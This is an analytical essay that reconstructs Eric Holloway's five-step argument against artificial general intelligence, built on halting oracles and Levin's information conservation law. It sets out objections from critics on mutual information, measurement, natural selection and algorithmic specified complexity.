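# Objections to Eric Holloway's Argument Against Artificial General Intelligence

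## Holloway's argument and the terms it uses

Eric Holloway is an American computer engineer who argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible. AGI is a computer system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Holloway's argument rests on two theorems. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no computer program can solve a certain problem about programs, and Leonid Levin later proved that computation and chance cannot create a certain kind of information. Holloway holds that people do solve this problem and create this information. He therefore rejects computationalism, the view that the human mind is a computation, so some program could in principle do what the mind does.

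Holloway earned his doctorate at Baylor University under Robert Marks, who has co-written work with William Dembski. Dembski supplied much of the mathematics of intelligent design (ID), the claim that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than evolution does. Holloway is now a senior fellow of the Discovery Institute's Walter Bradley Center and writes for its website, Mind Matters. He has posted in online debates as EricMH and yters.

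### Programs, oracles and coin flips

The programs in these theorems run on a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a finite list of rules and has unlimited memory. It can compute anything an ordinary computer can. Some programs stop and others loop forever, and the halting problem is the task of deciding, for every program, whether it ever stops. Turing proved by contradiction that no program can do this. Suppose a program H could. Then a second program, G, could run H on G's own code, loop forever if H outputs "stops", and stop if H outputs "loops". H is wrong about G either way, so H cannot exist.

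A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that solves the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do. Theorists still find the idea useful, and they can assume an oracle in a proof without believing that one exists. For example, in *Program Size, Oracles, and the Jump Operation* (1977), Gregory Chaitin studied questions about the size of programs by asking what a computation could do if it could consult a halting oracle.

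The second theorem is about information, which coin flips can illustrate. Compare two runs of 100 flips, one all heads and the other a jumble of heads and tails. A fair coin gives either exact sequence with the same probability, 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, yet only the first would make anyone suspect the coin. The two sequences differ in their Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string x. A very short program can print "heads" 100 times, but the jumble most likely has no program much shorter than itself, so its K is about 100 bits. Fewer than 2⁸⁰ programs are shorter than 80 bits, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so fewer than one sequence in a million has a program that short. (Changing the programming language can change K by up to a constant, which matters for strings of only 100 flips. The theory is really about much longer strings.)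 No program can compute K for every string, because checking that a program is the shortest would mean running all the shorter candidates, and some of those never stop.

Algorithmic mutual information, I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), is the number of bits saved by describing x and y together rather than separately. The jumbled sequence and an exact copy of it each take about 100 bits to describe alone, and the pair takes hardly more than one of them, so their mutual information is about 100 bits. Two jumbled sequences from separate coins take about 200 bits together, so their mutual information is roughly zero. The run of 100 heads has almost no mutual information with any string, because its description is so short that there is little to save.

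Holloway often moves between compressibility and mutual information. In a thread on the Peaceful Science forum, *Eric Holloway: Wrap up Experiment on Mutual Information*, he adopts the premise that "compressible bitstrings are themselves instances of algorithmic mutual information". Under the definition above, however, 100 heads in a row has almost no mutual information with anything, even though it is about as compressible as a string can be.

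### The argument in five steps

Holloway has given his case in pieces, across essays and forum posts. Put in order, it runs:

1. All computation is a mixture of determinism and chance.
2. No mixture of determinism and chance can create mutual information with an independent target, meaning a string fixed in advance that plays no part in the process under test.
3. Humans do create such information.
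4. A halting oracle could create it.
5. So the human mind is not a program, and AGI is impossible.

The first three steps already lead to the negative conclusion about the mind. The fourth adds an alternative, which Holloway wants because the information would otherwise exist "for no reason", as he puts it in the Peaceful Science thread.

Few people would quarrel with the first premise. An ordinary program always gives the same output for the same input unless it uses randomness. Holloway applies the premise to machine learning in "Can AI Create its Own Information?", an article for Mind Matters. He writes the training data as D and the training algorithm as T, so that the trained model is T(D), a function applied to data that humans made. In another Peaceful Science thread, *Intelligence and Halting Oracles*, he extends the premise beyond computers, holding that no physical process can solve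 the halting problem and concluding that intelligence "transcends the physical world". If the argument works, it counts against a physical mind as much as against a thinking machine.

Holloway supports the second premise with Levin's theorem, a conservation law for information that he calls the law of information non-growth. Suppose someone flips a coin 100 times and seals the jumbled result in an envelope. A program with no access to the envelope can run for any length of time and toss any number of its own coins, but the chance that its output saves 20 bits in describing the sealed sequence is still only about one in a million. In *An Artificial Controversy*, an essay on how he came to his view, Holloway pairs this theorem with the data processing inequality, an older result of the same kind from Claude Shannon's information theory, by which processing data never increases the information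 it carries about its source. He writes that he went to Baylor expecting to learn which theorems contradicted Dembski, but decided that these two supported Dembski. Complex specified information (CSI), Dembski's marker of design, seemed to Holloway a refined form of mutual information that also requires the target to be independent.

In *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Possible! Really…?*, his fullest case against what he calls strong AI there, Holloway says Levin's law implies that no program can discover mathematical truths "outside the limits of its code" or invent a device that the code did not already contain implicitly. Levin's theorem is narrower than this, since it concerns only the information one string has about another, under set conditions.

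The argument then depends on the third premise, the only one about people. Holloway's main evidence is the history of invention. Mathematics, science and engineering are full of novelties that he finds hard to explain as implicit in the brain or the environment. He adds that programmers reliably write code that halts, although no program can check halting in general, and that nobody has fully automated programming. He made this last claim around 2019, before language models were writing software in bulk, and it is now the weakest part of his evidence. *An Artificial Controversy* also cites "human computation", in which people do the steps of a computing process that are trivial for them but hard for algorithms.

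A person cannot guess the flips sealed in the envelope any better than a program can. So the premise needs a different sort of target, one that people do hit, and mathematical truth is the natural candidate. Kurt Gödel believed that informal arguments could answer any mathematical question, even though no formal system can. In *Forbidden Information*, Levin tries to close this loophole by arguing that nobody can create significant information about a specific mathematical sequence. If he is right, human mathematicians are not exempt from his law, and Holloway has to find an exemption elsewhere.

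A halting oracle would be exempt because it can settle whether any shorter program prints the jumbled flips. One lists the shorter programs, discards those the oracle marks as never stopping, and runs the rest to see what they print. An oracle therefore makes K computable and gives access to facts that no program can reach in general. In *Human intelligence as a halting oracle* (2018), Holloway uses the example of a lazy inventor who describes the software he wants and has a computer scan every possible program until it finds one that fits. The scan can get stuck on programs that run forever. Running the candidates in turns, a few steps each, avoids this but is very slow, and an oracle would speed up the search by discarding the programs that never stop. The example falls short of the premise, since the slow search eventually finds the same program. For the claim about information, Holloway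 refers readers to a separate formal proof. He credits the idea of modelling the mind as an oracle to Jonathan Bartlett, a colleague at the Bradley Center, and allows that the human oracle may be only a partial one.

*Could AI think like a human, given infinite resources?* (2019) states the conclusion in its subtitle: "Given that the human mind is a halting oracle, the answer is no".

### Proving a negative

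Holloway uses the term "algorithm of the gaps" for the objection that nobody can rule out an algorithm that has not yet been found. He thinks the objection rests on a mistake about science. In *Is True Artificial Intelligence Possible?* (2024), he points out that physicists do not test each new design for a perpetual motion machine, because the conservation of energy rules them all out. He argues that the halting problem and the conservation law for information limit algorithms in the same way, so if the human mind exceeds even one of these limits, it is not an algorithm. William Rapaport, a computer scientist who defends computationalism in *Will AI Succeed?*, agrees that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable, but he adds that no such argument has won general acceptance.

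Holloway's second comparison in the 2024 article fits his position better. John Bell derived an inequality that any theory without action at a distance must satisfy, but it took experiments on entangled particles to show that nature violates it. Holloway has theorems that limit what algorithms can do. His counterpart to Bell's experiments would have to be a measurement of human performance, and in the same article he proposes using ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, for this measurement.

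Holloway also narrows his conclusion by accepting that, if the physical world is finite and discrete, some program must exist that reproduces everything a person ever does. Those actions would amount to a finite string of symbols, and a program can print any finite string, if only by listing it verbatim. He calls such a program a "regurgence" and considers it no more intelligent than a video recording. But he denies that a much shorter program would do. In the coin example, the 100 jumbled flips can be listed but, unlike the 100 heads, have no short recipe, and Holloway conjectures that the same is true of human creativity.

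### What he has added since

Holloway's author page on Mind Matters summarises his December 2024 article as asking how the brain could generate thoughts if AI, which is quite unlike the brain, can only copy them, and copy them badly. He developed the point in May 2025 in *Why the Theory That the Brain Is Like a Computer Is Wrong*. He argues that modern AI needs huge amounts of fast, precise and synchronised calculation, whereas the brain's electrical activity is slow and noisy, and that backpropagation, the method that trains neural networks, has no counterpart in the brain. He concludes that the better AI gets, the less likely it is that the brain runs the mind, and that the brain is at best a "receiver".

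This argument differs from the five steps and fits poorly with them. The article grants that computation exceeds human abilities "in many realms", and describes extreme calculation as the only known way to bring computers to the level of the human mind. Someone who accepted the whole article would have reason to doubt that brains compute minds, but not that AGI is possible.

*How the Physicalist Theory of Mind Blows Itself Up*, a companion piece from the same month, argues that computationalists must accept an immaterial soul, on the grounds that if the mind is a program, and programs are immaterial logic, then the source of consciousness is immaterial. A computationalist can reply that a program does nothing until a physical machine runs it, and that the mind is the process of running it. The article's conclusion is also compatible with AGI.

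Holloway keeps his older conclusion in the 2025 podcasts he recorded with Marks. *Why the Human Mind Is Not and Cannot Be a Meat Computer* summarises the conversation as claiming that AI will never fully replicate human cognition and that only human minds generate genuinely new ideas. Holloway now supports this conclusion with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The argument is that people can see that these statements are true, so people exceed any algorithm. The physicist Roger Penrose made this argument famous, and his books are listed first in the notes to *Non-Algorithmic Mind*, an earlier podcast with Holloway. The argument works only if people can also know that the system is consistent, which is hard to know about a system as complicated as a human reasoner.

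### The critics

Most people who responded to Holloway wrote about evolution. He had used the same theorems to argue that natural processes cannot create the information in living things, and biologists and computer scientists addressed that claim first.

Joshua Swamidass, a computational biologist who founded Peaceful Science, engaged most directly with the claims about minds. He disputes the third and fourth premises. In *Intelligence and Halting Oracles*, he replied that there is "zero evidence" that human intelligence is a halting oracle or creates information from scratch in Levin's sense, and argued that a halting oracle is logically impossible. Holloway divides his core claim into a theorem, that randomness and determinism cannot generate mutual information, and a second claim, that this theorem maps measurably onto the world. Swamidass also rejects the second claim. These objections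 apply to the argument against AGI as it stands, because they concern what humans can do.

Joe Felsenstein, a population geneticist writing at the Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolutionary biology, objects to the use of the second premise against natural selection. In *Is Algorithmic Specified Complexity Useless for Analyzing Evolution?* (2019), he sets aside whether Holloway's quantity is conserved and asks what it has to do with fitness. The quantity, algorithmic specified complexity (ASC), is a string's improbability under a chance model, in bits, minus the length of its shortest description in a given context. For a fair coin, the run of 100 heads has a high ASC and the jumble has an ASC of about zero. Felsenstein sees no reason why fitter organisms should be easier to describe. His objection doesn't apply to a claim about computers, which don't need to evolve by natural selection.

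Holloway and David Nemati published a proof that algorithmic specified complexity (ASC) is conserved. Tom English criticized the proof at The Skeptical Zone, a forum where supporters and opponents of intelligent design argue. According to Felsenstein's post, English found errors in it and constructed simple counterexamples. These objections damage the published proof, but Holloway's argument about machines doesn't need it, because Levin's theorem is a separate result.

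Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist who blogs at Recursivity, criticised Dembski long before Holloway joined the debate. He and Wesley Elsberry objected that Dembski's proof requires a target independent of the process at work, and that Dembski's own targets are not independent. Felsenstein pressed this point on Holloway in *Eric Holloway needs our help* (2018). The objection concerns the second premise, and it also applies to AI if the targets that AI systems hit are not independent of their training data. Shallit has also defended computationalism directly, in *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer* (2016), though he was arguing against the psychologist Robert Epstein.

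## Whether the conservation law for information applies

Holloway's second premise is that no combination of computation and chance can create mutual information with an independent target. Nobody in the debate rejects the theorem behind it. In the Peaceful Science thread *We Are Mystified by Eric Holloway* (2018), Swamidass wrote that he had never contested the law, only Holloway's use of it on empirical data. The dispute is therefore about what the law covers and whether anyone can check it against real strings.

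### What Levin proved

The law has two parts, one for computation without randomness and one for computation with it. Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, proves both, and Vereshchagin (2019), in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*, restates them in bits. For the first part, take a string x, a program A that turns x into an output A(x), and any string y. Then

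I(A(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + c_A

The output shares at most c_A more bits with y than the input did, where c_A is a constant that depends on the program but not on either string. The constant accounts for whatever the programmer put into the code. For example, a program that contains y can print it from an empty input. The constant never needs to be much larger than the program's shortest description, so it is negligible for a short program, but it could be very large for an AI model with a trillion bits of weights.

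In the second part the program also receives a random string z, drawn from a distribution that some program can compute. Writing E for the average over all the values z might take, and ⟨x,z⟩ for the two strings together,

E[2^I(⟨x,z⟩:y)] ≤ 2^(I(x:y) + c)

The law limits the average of 2 raised to the power of the information, so large gains must be very rare. The chance of gaining k bits beyond the constant is at most 1 in 2ᵏ. Levin explains the law by saying that "torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime".

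The target y must be fixed because the same y appears on both sides of each inequality. The average in the second part is over the coin flips, with y held constant, so the inequality doesn't apply if y changes with the flips.

The inequalities hold for every fixed target y, including one the process already had access to. But in that case I(x:y) is already large, and it is unremarkable for the output to share thousands of bits with y. The law implies that the output will share almost nothing with y only when I(x:y) is close to zero. So anyone who wants to conclude from a large overlap that computation and chance could not have produced it must first show that the target was independent of everything that went into the process.

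### A copy of 1,000 coin flips

If a machine copies A, the result of 1,000 fair coin flips, then A and its copy share about 1,000 bits, just as the 100 jumbled flips and their copy shared about 100. This requires no mind, only chance to produce A and a trivial computation to copy it.

Copying A does not violate the law. A was an input to the copier, so when A is the target, the right-hand side is already about 1,000 bits. If the target is instead a string B of flips from another coin, A shares practically no information with B, and copying A, even a million times, doesn't change that.

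A participant in the thread *Intelligence and Halting Oracles* put the copying objection to Holloway. By 2 October 2018, Holloway had granted that duplication did "seem to contradict the law of information non-growth" and promised a formal resolution. He later argued in the thread that the function that makes the copy must share at least as much information with the original as the copy does.

Holloway's inequality is wrong for an ordinary copier. As a participant in *We Are Mystified by Eric Holloway* pointed out, the function is a one-line instruction to set each symbol of the copy equal to the matching symbol of the original. The same line copies a random string or the whole of English Wikipedia, so it can share almost no information with either. The inequality holds if "the function" means the copier with A already loaded, but then it means only that the copy came from A.

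Some of the confusion came from the word "new". Copying something creates mutual information between the original and the copy, by definition. The copy adds no content, however, because the pair takes no more bits to describe than the original alone. A post in *Intelligence and Halting Oracles* drew this distinction and allowed that Holloway was right if "new" means added content.

Holloway next answered, in *We Are Mystified by Eric Holloway*, that whenever natural laws seem to produce mutual information, further analysis will show that it "came from somewhere else where it pre-existed". This led him to accept that even duplication appeared to require some kind of intelligent design and that all order is evidence of it. One reply was that deterministic processes produce mutual information everywhere, for instance between the temperatures on two neighbouring city blocks, because one cause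 has many effects. Coin flips are an even harder case for Holloway's answer, because the 1,000 bits that A and its copy share did not exist anywhere before anyone tossed the coin.

Other critics said that Holloway was applying a law about a whole system to one of its parts. One of them said that for DNA, the system would have to include everything that causally interacts with it, out to the sun and the space it radiates into. This critic granted that the total does not increase, but noted that two copies of a genome are a minuscule part of the total and that Holloway had shown nothing about that part. Swamidass made the same point in *The Law of Information Non Growth* (2018), where he gave three conditions for the law: a deterministic world, an account of the whole system, and perfect knowledge of every detail.

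Only the second condition is right for Levin's law. Holloway correctly objected that the law covers random as well as deterministic processes. Its truth also doesn't depend on what anyone knows, although checking it does. The second condition seriously weakens Holloway's argument, because x has to include every input. If x omits one, the overlap between output and target can grow without violating the law.

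This condition is easier to meet for computers than for organisms, since engineers can in principle list a machine's program, training data, prompts and random numbers. Holloway can accept the objection for computers, because he already describes a trained model as a function of data that humans made. But people's inputs must be counted too. A physicist whose theory fits the world has spent years taking in information about it, so the fit is not evidence that the physicist created information until someone subtracts what the physicist took in.

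Holloway conceded that he had "mistakenly over applied" the law after he considered a random start. If chance supplies a string and a machine keeps copying it, mutual information can grow without limit and "there is no mind necessary". In *We Are Mystified by Eric Holloway* he added that he had neglected the independence criterion, and that the example refuted his "overly broad statement that only intelligence can create any MI". He kept a narrower claim, that "intelligence is required if the target is independent". He made the concession on or after 11 October 2018, the date of a Swamidass post that precedes it. Felsenstein wrote about him at the Panda's Thumb that November, when his views seemed unchanged, according to the opening post of the Peaceful Science discussion.

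He soon limited the concession in *The Law of Information Non Growth*, saying that his example needed fair coin flips and that the law would apply again without them. But any string that takes 1,000 bits to describe will share about 1,000 bits with its copy, whether it came from a coin, a genome or a novelist. Using a coin only rules out the reply that somebody designed the original, and where the original got its content is a separate question from how much information it shares with its copy.

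The narrowed claim is consistent with Levin's theorem, but Holloway must still find independent targets, which he thought were plentiful. He offered an organism's DNA and its environment as an example, but critics rejected it because natural selection correlates the two. He also asserted that "our minds are independent of physical reality". A participant who shared his rejection of materialism objected that physical variables plainly affect decisions and emotions, and that a scientific argument should not depend on one disputed theory of the mind. A more serious problem for the case against AGI is that Holloway cannot assume minds are independent of physical processes, because that is close to what he set out to prove.

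### Measuring what two strings share

Swamidass's other objection was that nobody can measure the quantity in the law. A file compressor such as gzip gives only an upper bound on K(x), because the compressed file and the decompressor together are one description of x, and there may always be a shorter one. Swamidass's example in *The Law of Information Non Growth* is a pseudorandom number generator that starts from the number 12934824840 and prints a billion bits. The number fits in 34 bits and the generator is a short program, so the output's K is tiny. Someone who sees only the output will find no pattern and estimate its information content at a billion bits.

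Mutual information, K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), is harder to bound than K. A compressor overestimates all three terms. Its errors on the first two raise the result and its error on the third lowers it, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Holloway himself quoted a related theorem by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who wrote the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity. They had shown that no program can approximate their normalised version of mutual information from above or from below.

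He nevertheless thought that experiments could demonstrate the law. He posted some in *Eric Holloway: Wrap up Experiment on Mutual Information*, a thread that opened in September or early October 2018, before his concession. His measure used the length of a string after Lempel–Ziv (LZ) compression, which replaces repeated phrases with references to earlier ones, in place of K. If LZ would have lengthened a string, his code kept the original and added a one-bit flag, then subtracted one bit from the final answer to compensate. In his trials with random strings, processing X never increased the information it shared with Y.

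Swamidass reran the code and found that this success was uninformative because Holloway's program was comparing zero with zero. At a length of 1,000 bits, the compressor could not shorten any random string, so each came out at 1,001 bits. Two such strings total 2,002 bits when compressed separately and 2,001 when compressed as a pair. The difference is one bit, and subtracting the extra bit leaves zero. Swamidass added a control that compared a random string Y with itself, for which the correct result is the full length of Y, and the measure failed it every time.

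Holloway spotted a bug in the control, which had compared Y with a different string. Swamidass fixed the bug and got the same result. Holloway had also predicted that the measure would work on long enough strings, so Swamidass tried 10,000 bits, and the measure still showed no information shared between a random string and itself. In his closing comment, Holloway extrapolated from a plot that the measure would turn positive at about 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes. A reply in *We Are Mystified by Eric Holloway* said that it never would, and that a value slightly above zero would in any case be a poor result because the right answer is the whole length of Y.

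The LZ measure also overestimated shared information in some cases. Holloway tested it on two strings made up entirely of 1s, which have almost no information to share. In every trial, it gave a higher figure than his own formula for the true value. He later used false positives of this kind to show that the measure did not always give zero.

Swamidass's replacement used gzip, which passed the control every time. Holloway then showed that this measure can be above zero even when two strings share no information. Gzip makes a random string slightly longer, apparently because of its file overhead. If the overhead is h bits, two unrelated random strings of n bits give (n + h) + (n + h) − (2n + h) = h, not zero. Holloway compared a random string with strings generated at eleven different proportions of 1s, from none to all, and the gzip measure was above zero each time. Swamidass's own version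 had also never returned zero for two unrelated random strings, but he had listed this as a failure of Holloway's prediction.

Holloway agreed with Swamidass that a computable measure cannot keep every property of the real quantity, but thought that "we can pick and choose properties". He chose to keep the property that independent random strings should not register as related. This is a reasonable choice, and it gives a valid but limited test. Very few pairs of random strings can be compressed by many bits, so a pair that compresses well was probably not generated by two independent random sources. But copying a string also produces such a pair, as does a loop that prints 1s. A positive result is therefore evidence only against chance, and Holloway needs evidence against chance and computation together.

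Holloway also asked Swamidass to fill in the missing step between "compression is uncomputable" and "the law is not a valid empirical claim". Swamidass did not, but a standard argument supplies part of it. Suppose a program never overstates the information that two strings share. A second program could search through all pairs of strings until the first reports more than a billion bits, then print one string of that pair. A string cannot share more bits than its own description contains, so the printed string must have a K of about a billion. But the second program is itself a description of that string, and it may be only a few thousand bits long. This contradiction means that a program that never overstates shared information cannot report much more than its own length. Holloway's defence had been that a measured value is a lower limit on the true one, so that any positive measurement would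 show that the strings really do share information. No general-purpose measure can guarantee such a lower limit for large amounts of information.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a comparable limit for Shannon's mutual information, which concerns random variables rather than single strings. Without assumptions about the distribution, no high-confidence lower bound estimated from N samples can exceed the order of ln N. Doubling the bound therefore requires roughly squaring the number of samples.

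Holloway's best defence is practical success. Li and Vitányi used compressors to sort objects into clusters by similarity, and the method works well. Holloway argued, surely rightly, that it could not work if the approximations bore no relation to the true quantity. Swamidass replied that he used information theory every day and that it was "just not useful for what you are trying to do with it". He had a good reason for saying so. Clustering only requires knowing whether one object is closer to a second than to a third, and researchers can check the clusters against groupings they already know. A constant error such as gzip's overhead may do no harm. Holloway needs to know whether shared information increased during a process by more than the law's error terms, with every input counted. A critic in *We Are Mystified by Eric Holloway* made a simpler version of this point, that finding some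 mutual information does not show that any of it is new.

None of this weakens the second premise as a statement about computers, because Levin's inequality is true of every program, whether or not anyone can compute its terms. The measurement problem affects the third premise, that humans do create such information, because Holloway has no theorem to support it and would have to measure the information.

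### What a computer still cannot do

When the claim is limited to independent targets, the law does imply that a computer cannot produce some outputs. Vereshchagin proves that if a program p prints an infinite sequence, the sequence shares at most K(p) bits of information, plus a constant, with any target. One such target is the list of answers to the halting problem for all programs of up to n bits. This list contains only about n bits of information, since anyone who knows how many of the programs halt can run them all in turns until that many have halted. So a 1,000-bit program with no input cannot print the correct answers for all programs of up to 2,000 bits, however long it runs. Adding coin flips would help only by luck, and the odds halve with each extra bit. If the program were given data, the data would help by as much information as they already share with the answers.

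This limit is real, but it rules out little. Given the statement of a provable theorem, a short program can search through every possible proof and print the first that works. By Levin's measure, the proof shares hardly more information with any target than the statement does, even if the search took a thousand years and nobody had ever thought of the proof. Levin ignores the speed of computation in most of the article, but people want computers mostly for their speed. Holloway's claim that no program can discover truths "outside the limits of its code" is therefore much weaker than it sounds, because those limits include every consequence of the code and of whatever data the program receives.

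One exception is a program, described by Vereshchagin, that reads a number n, runs every program of up to n bits in turns, and prints each result as it arrives. The printing ends once the last program that will ever halt has halted. The tape then holds at least about n bits of information, although the number n itself takes only about log n bits to write. The law for finite outputs doesn't cover this program because it never halts, and no computable rule lets an observer determine in every case that the list is complete.

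Levin expects the products of human minds to obey the same limit. Under his Independence Postulate, a sequence that can be located in the physical world shares very little information with a sequence defined by a mathematical property, at most the combined length of the directions for locating the first and the definition of the second. One of his examples compares the library of all mathematical publications with the set of all true statements of arithmetic shorter than 10¹⁰ symbols. Holloway can reject the postulate, since it is not a theorem, but to do so on evidence he would have to show that the library holds more information about those truths than mathematicians could have got from computation, chance and what they started with.

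## Natural selection, the environment and intelligent design

Levin's conservation law covers a process together with all its inputs, and an organism's environment is one of its inputs. In *We Are Mystified by Eric Holloway*, a participant described bacteria exposed to streptomycin, an antibiotic that slows their growth. A few daughter cells carry mutations that weaken the drug's effect. These cells grow faster and make up a growing share of the population, so the population's DNA comes to reflect a fact about its surroundings. Another participant replied that biologists have long seen natural selection as transferring information from the environment into the organism.

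### Selection on a 100-bit genome

The bits can be counted in a simplified case where the environment is a string of 100 coin flips and the genome is a string of 100 flips from another coin. The two strings are unrelated, so they agree at about 50 positions and share practically no information. In each round the genome produces a copy with one random bit flipped, and the better match to the environment survives. Half of all flips help when 50 bits are wrong, but only one in 100 helps when a single wrong bit remains. Correcting every bit takes 100/50 + 100/49 + … + 100/1 rounds on average, or about 450.

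The shared information grows slowly at first. At 75 matches, there are about 2⁷⁸ ways to choose which 25 positions are wrong, so someone who has the genome still needs about 78 bits to work out the environment, only about 22 fewer than without it. The saving rises to about 56 bits at 90 matches and the full 100 bits at 100 matches.

The information shared between the genome and the environment has risen from about 0 to 100 bits without breaking Levin's law. Every round of selection compares the genome with the environment, so the environment is an input, and the inputs already share 100 bits with it at the start. The genome will share practically no information with a second, unrelated environment that is never used in the comparison, however long selection continues.

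The example shows that copying, chance and comparison are enough to move information from an environment into a genome. It doesn't prove that evolution produced any particular organ, because real environments are not lists of correct genes, and a mutation that would help in combination with others may do nothing by itself.

Critics pointed out that Holloway overlooks this link when he claims that DNA and environment are "pretty independent". One of them noted in the same thread that the claim undercuts his own case, because if DNA and environment share little information, there is little need for a designer to explain it. Holloway could reply that he meant causal independence, which would make the match between the two a puzzle. But selection is a causal connection, so he would have to show that it is missing or too weak. One participant observed that even physicists find it hard to isolate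 a system completely from its surroundings.

In the thread, Swamidass also offered cancer as an example of natural processes producing functional information. Holloway answered that cancer seems to be a corruption of existing structure. His answer correctly counts the healthy genome as an input but leaves out how the surrounding tissue affects which tumour cells survive.

### What an AI can learn from

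Holloway (2023), in *Can AI Create its Own Information?*, treats an AI as a system with one input, the human-made dataset D. After the training step T, a further function G generates new data. He measures information by Shannon entropy, H, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to record the outcome of a random variable. A function can merge several outcomes into one but cannot split one into several, so it never raises entropy:

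H(G(T(D))) ≤ H(T(D)) ≤ H(D)

He concludes that AI is "forever indebted to human content creators" and will never take over human creativity. The theme came up again when he and Marks appeared on the Mind Matters podcast *AI Language Models* (2025), whose host introduced AI-generated language as dependent on "artistic thievery".

The inequality is correct for functions of D alone. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, and random numbers add entropy. If a program ignores its dataset and prints 1,000 coin flips, its output has 1,000 bits of entropy, even if H(D) is zero. Holloway is unlikely to call this output creative. He can repair the argument by replacing entropy with information about an independent target, which coin flips increase only by luck, but the argument is then the same as his second premise.

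Even without randomness, the inequality limits how much information the output has but doesn't specify what the output is. Suppose D consists of two 500-digit prime numbers. Their product has no more entropy than D, yet D doesn't contain it. The limit is also very loose for a large dataset. An old estimate puts English at roughly one bit per character, so a trillion characters of text hold about a trillion bits, and a million-character novel holds about a million. A model could write a great many new novels before reaching the limit.

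A more serious gap is that D need not be the only input. Holloway's critics raised the environment objection about organisms. Extending it to machines is an inference, but the mathematics is the same. If a system also receives sensor readings S, the limit becomes H(D,S), which can exceed H(D) by as much as H(S). A robot that measures the temperature of a lake every hour for a year collects 8,760 readings that no person wrote. An AI that proposes a chemical reaction and receives the experimental result is in the same position as the 100-bit genome, except that it can choose its trials more cleverly.

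Automatic checkers help in a different way, by letting a system test its guesses. A program that verifies proofs does this even though, by Levin's measure, it adds as little information as one that searches for them. Similarly, a chess program can learn strong play from the rules by playing against itself, without using any human games. The rules fit on a page, and by Levin's measure the finished player may hold little more information than the rules, the learning program and its random numbers. Holloway's inequality holds in both cases, but it doesn't limit the chess program to imitating people.

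Holloway could answer that people build the sensors and write the checkers. They do, but a person who builds a thermometer does not supply its readings. Holloway could also say that any order the sensors detect came from a designer, since he holds in *We Are Mystified by Eric Holloway* that all order is evidence of intelligent design. One participant there observed that the information life needed could then have entered at the origin of the universe, which is compatible with evolution. It is also compatible with AGI, because a machine can learn from an orderly world no matter who put the order there.

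### Algorithmic specified complexity

Holloway's arguments about biology and about machines share a premise. Both appear on Mind Matters' *Information Theory* page, where a post defending intelligent design states that "intelligence can create information and computation cannot", and the post below it uses the conservation law to argue that AI is impossible.

The premise is older than Holloway's work. Shallit (2002), in a review of Dembski's book *No Free Lunch*, explains that an event has CSI, Dembski's marker of design, if it matches an improbable pattern that an intelligent agent can describe from background knowledge. Dembski claims that no algorithm, chance process or combination of the two can generate CSI, so his claim already applied to computers as well as organisms.

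ASC is a more exact descendant of this idea. For a string x, a chance model p and a context C,

ASC(x, C, p) = −log₂ p(x) − K(x|C)

where K(x|C) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it can consult C. For 100 heads from a fair coin, the first term is 100 bits. If "100 heads" takes 10 bits to describe in the context, its ASC is 90. The jumbled sequence still scores about zero. The context matters a great deal, however. If C contains a copy of the jumble, the jumble scores about as high as the heads.

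*Algorithmic Specified Complexity* (Ewert, Dembski and Marks, 2014) motivates its measure, ASC, with the difference between the Eiffel Tower and a heap of the same parts. *Algorithmic Specified Complexity in the Game of Life* (Ewert, Dembski and Marks, 2015) applies ASC to a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and reports high values for machines that hobbyists had built there. This use is reasonable because ASC separates elaborate patterns from random ones. But a pattern's ASC depends only on the pattern, the context and the chance model. A machine would get the same score whether a hobbyist built it or a search program found it, so high ASC cannot show that a mind did something a program could not.

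High ASC does count against the chance model. If a string's ASC is at least k, then p(x) is at most 2⁻ᵏ × 2^(−K(x|C)). The terms 2^(−K(x|C)) sum to at most 1 over all strings, provided no program in the language is the beginning of another. So the probability that p produces any string with an ASC of k or more is at most 1 in 2ᵏ.

The guarantee applies only to outcomes drawn from p, and Swamidass objected that p may be wrong. If the coin has two heads, 100 heads in a row has probability 1, and its ASC is −10 instead of the 90 calculated for a fair coin. In *Eric Holloway: Algorithmic Specified Complexity*, Swamidass argued that biologists cannot write down the right p because they don't know all the natural causes or how the known causes interact, and because most of those causes depend on information outside the DNA sequence. Each omission can raise ASC. He concluded that ignorance of p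 is the most likely explanation of a high score.

Holloway had accepted in the same discussion that p should include all possible causes of chance and necessity. In his closing reply he denied that p had to be exact. He suggested subtracting an extra term to correct for possible overestimation, and said a very large ASC would usually survive moderate errors. Both points are fair if someone can put a limit on the error, which is the difficulty Swamidass raised. Holloway also argued that a wrong model underestimates ASC on average, but he averaged over strings drawn from the estimated model. Real strings come from the true process, and averaging over those reverses the result, so a wrong model makes events look more improbable on average than they are. The two-headed coin is an extreme example, with an error of 100 bits.

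Holloway also explained how ASC relates to mutual information. If p(x) is 2^(−K(x)), so that strings with short descriptions are likely, ASC becomes K(x) − K(x|C), which is the information x shares with a fully compressed context. This choice of p(x) connects ASC to Levin's law, but it also changes the scores, making 100 heads a likely outcome with an ASC close to zero.

Nemati and Holloway's attempt to prove that ASC is conserved appeared in *BIO-Complexity*, which Felsenstein describes as the Discovery Institute's house journal. Under the definition of ASC, however, even a trivial computation can raise it unless the chance model, p, takes that computation into account. For example, a program that discards its input and prints 100 heads turns a jumbled sequence with an ASC of zero into one with an ASC of 90 if p still describes a fair coin. If p describes the program's output instead, the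 ASC of the new sequence is −10.

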